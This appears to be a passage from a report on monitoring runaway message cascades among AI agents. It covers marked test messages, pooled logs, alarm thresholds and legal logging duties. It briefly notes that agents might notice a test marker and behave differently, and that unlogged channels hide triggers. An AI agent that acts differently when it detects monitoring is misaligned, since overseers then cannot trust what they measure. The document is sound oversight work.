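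### Sending marked test messages

An operator can also start cascades deliberately by sending harmless messages with a hidden marker. The software copies the marker to every message that a marked one triggers and logs all marked messages, whatever the normal sampling rate. The average size S of these cascades gives the branching ratio, m = 1 − 1/S. Levina and colleagues describe two similar methods: injecting tracer molecules into a neuron to see which other neurons they reach, and tracing a patient's contacts. They warn that tracing errors can affect the results.

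Marked test messages provide more direct evidence of triggering than ordinary traffic because the operator chooses when to send them. If the operator sends them at random times, a busy period can't explain why other agents reply. Measuring how single agents respond to prompts can also predict cascades, but the marked messages test the deployed network, with its real connections and memories.

Cascade sizes vary so much that a few tests aren't enough to estimate the branching ratio, m. With m = 0.9 and Poisson triggering, the average cascade size from 100 tests would typically fall between 7 and 13 messages, implying an m of 0.86 to 0.92. With 1,000 tests, the range for m narrows to 0.89–0.91. At m = 0.99, 1,000 tests would add about 100,000 messages to the network, and the average could still fall anywhere from about 70 to 130. The operator should start with a few tests and be able to stop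 every marked cascade.

The result applies only to messages like the test message. A routine stock query may trigger almost nothing in a network where a more contagious message would spread widely. The software may also lose the marker if an agent copies text to a website and another agent reads it there. Putting a distinctive, harmless phrase in the message itself could help the operator find unlogged channels like this, though agents might notice the phrase and respond differently.

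### Pooling logs across operators

In the earlier example of two companies whose agents trade with each other, each company mistook 45 of every 100 messages for external input, because the triggers were in the other company's log. The companies can find those triggers by matching message identifiers across their logs.

The companies may not need to share the messages themselves. If each company can tell whether an incoming request came from an agent or a person, it can label the 45 correctly and get the joint network's m of 0.95 from its own log. Several companies could then calculate m together by dividing their combined count of agent-triggered messages by their combined total. An outside overseer would need only those two counts from each company.

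Seismologists use a partial form of pooling. Li and colleagues counted earthquakes only within a study region, but to miss fewer triggers they also used records from about 100 kilometres around it and from the preceding 15 to 30 years. An operator could likewise use a partner's logs, or its own older logs, only to look up triggers. Pooling can't recover triggers from companies that don't take part.

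### Reporting a range and choosing an alarm level

An estimate of m should come with a range and the assumptions behind that range. For the weekly log with 1,000 unlabelled messages, a useful report might read: "m was between 0.80 and 0.92, so the average cascade had 5 to 12 messages. The log held a random 1% of chat messages, and a tenth of those had no trigger label. The range allows for missing labels and chance, but not for false labels or activity outside the chat."

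Reporting the average cascade size alongside m is important because a modest range in m can correspond to a large range in size. *Monitoring progress towards the elimination of measles in Iran* estimated m at 0.79 from the share of imported cases, with a 95% interval of 0.68 to 0.97. That interval implies an average outbreak of between 3 and 33 cases. A second estimate, based on outbreak sizes, was 0.83. The agreement is reassuring, but both estimates used the same case records, so they could share errors.

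The flu study by Cauchemez and colleagues is a good model for reporting assumptions. It had only six clusters of the new virus, and in three of them the first detected patient had caught it from a pig. The study estimated the branching ratio at 0.5, with a lower limit of 0.2. The team listed upper limits for different detection rates and degrees of unevenness in transmission, rather than choosing one. These ranged from about 0.8 to above 1, so readers could see which assumptions ruled out sustained spread.

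How high the estimate must be to justify an alarm depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the network is dangerously close to runaway. Acting makes sense if the expected cost of a missed warning exceeds that of a false alarm, which happens when

p > cost of false alarm/(cost of false alarm + cost of missed warning).

If a missed warning does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the operator should act when p is above about 2%. The upper end of the range for the branching ratio m therefore matters more than the best estimate, especially because missing labels and unlogged channels usually make m look too low.

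Too many false alarms are also dangerous, because people start to ignore them. An hourly check with a 2% chance of a false alarm would produce about 175 per year. A sensible compromise is to start with a minor response, such as logging more messages or lowering the limit on replies, and to pause agents only if further evidence supports the alarm.

### Current proposals and legal duties

Recent laws and proposals deal more with who an agent is and what it did than with what triggered it. *Article 12*, the main logging rule in the EU's AI Act, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the article doesn't mention triggers. It lists specific minimum contents, such as the start and end times of each use, only for certain biometric systems. A log could probably comply without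 any trigger labels, and many agent networks may not count as high-risk.

Companies that use high-risk systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

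Technical standards could still add trigger records. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* reported in spring 2026 that the two relevant standards were unfinished drafts. VDE, a German engineering association, lists the topics that one of them covers. The list includes how to choose which events to log but doesn't mention links between events.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposes linking each action to the agent that took it and tracking where that agent's prompts and data came from. These records could show whether another agent triggered the action. But the draft proposes a project to develop guidance rather than a legal duty, and the project would initially leave out external agents from untrusted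 sources, which may produce many of the triggers that a company can't trace.

Other proposals would register agents. Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted AI agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) describes a draft government plan to give agents a code linked to the person they act for. At first, only individuals could register, with one agent each, so the plan would miss networks of agents run by companies. Experts also warn that it could create security risks.

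A register doesn't record triggers, but it could help a company tell another company's agent from a human customer. Identifying agents may also reveal information about the people they act for. Flanagan (2026) raises this concern in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, after an Internet Engineering Task Force meeting that included a session on tracing agents' interactions and delegated tasks.

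The proposals that come closest to recording triggers are voluntary. Reid and colleagues recommend logging the full chain of agents' actions, including messages between them, and giving every running copy of an agent its own lasting identifier. Kube Agentic Networking, an open-source project, proposes passing the W3C header between agents along with identifiers for the agent and its user. Full chains are expensive to store and may expose private business. A rule requiring only a yes-or-no trigger label on a random sample of messages would be much cheaper and enough to estimate m.
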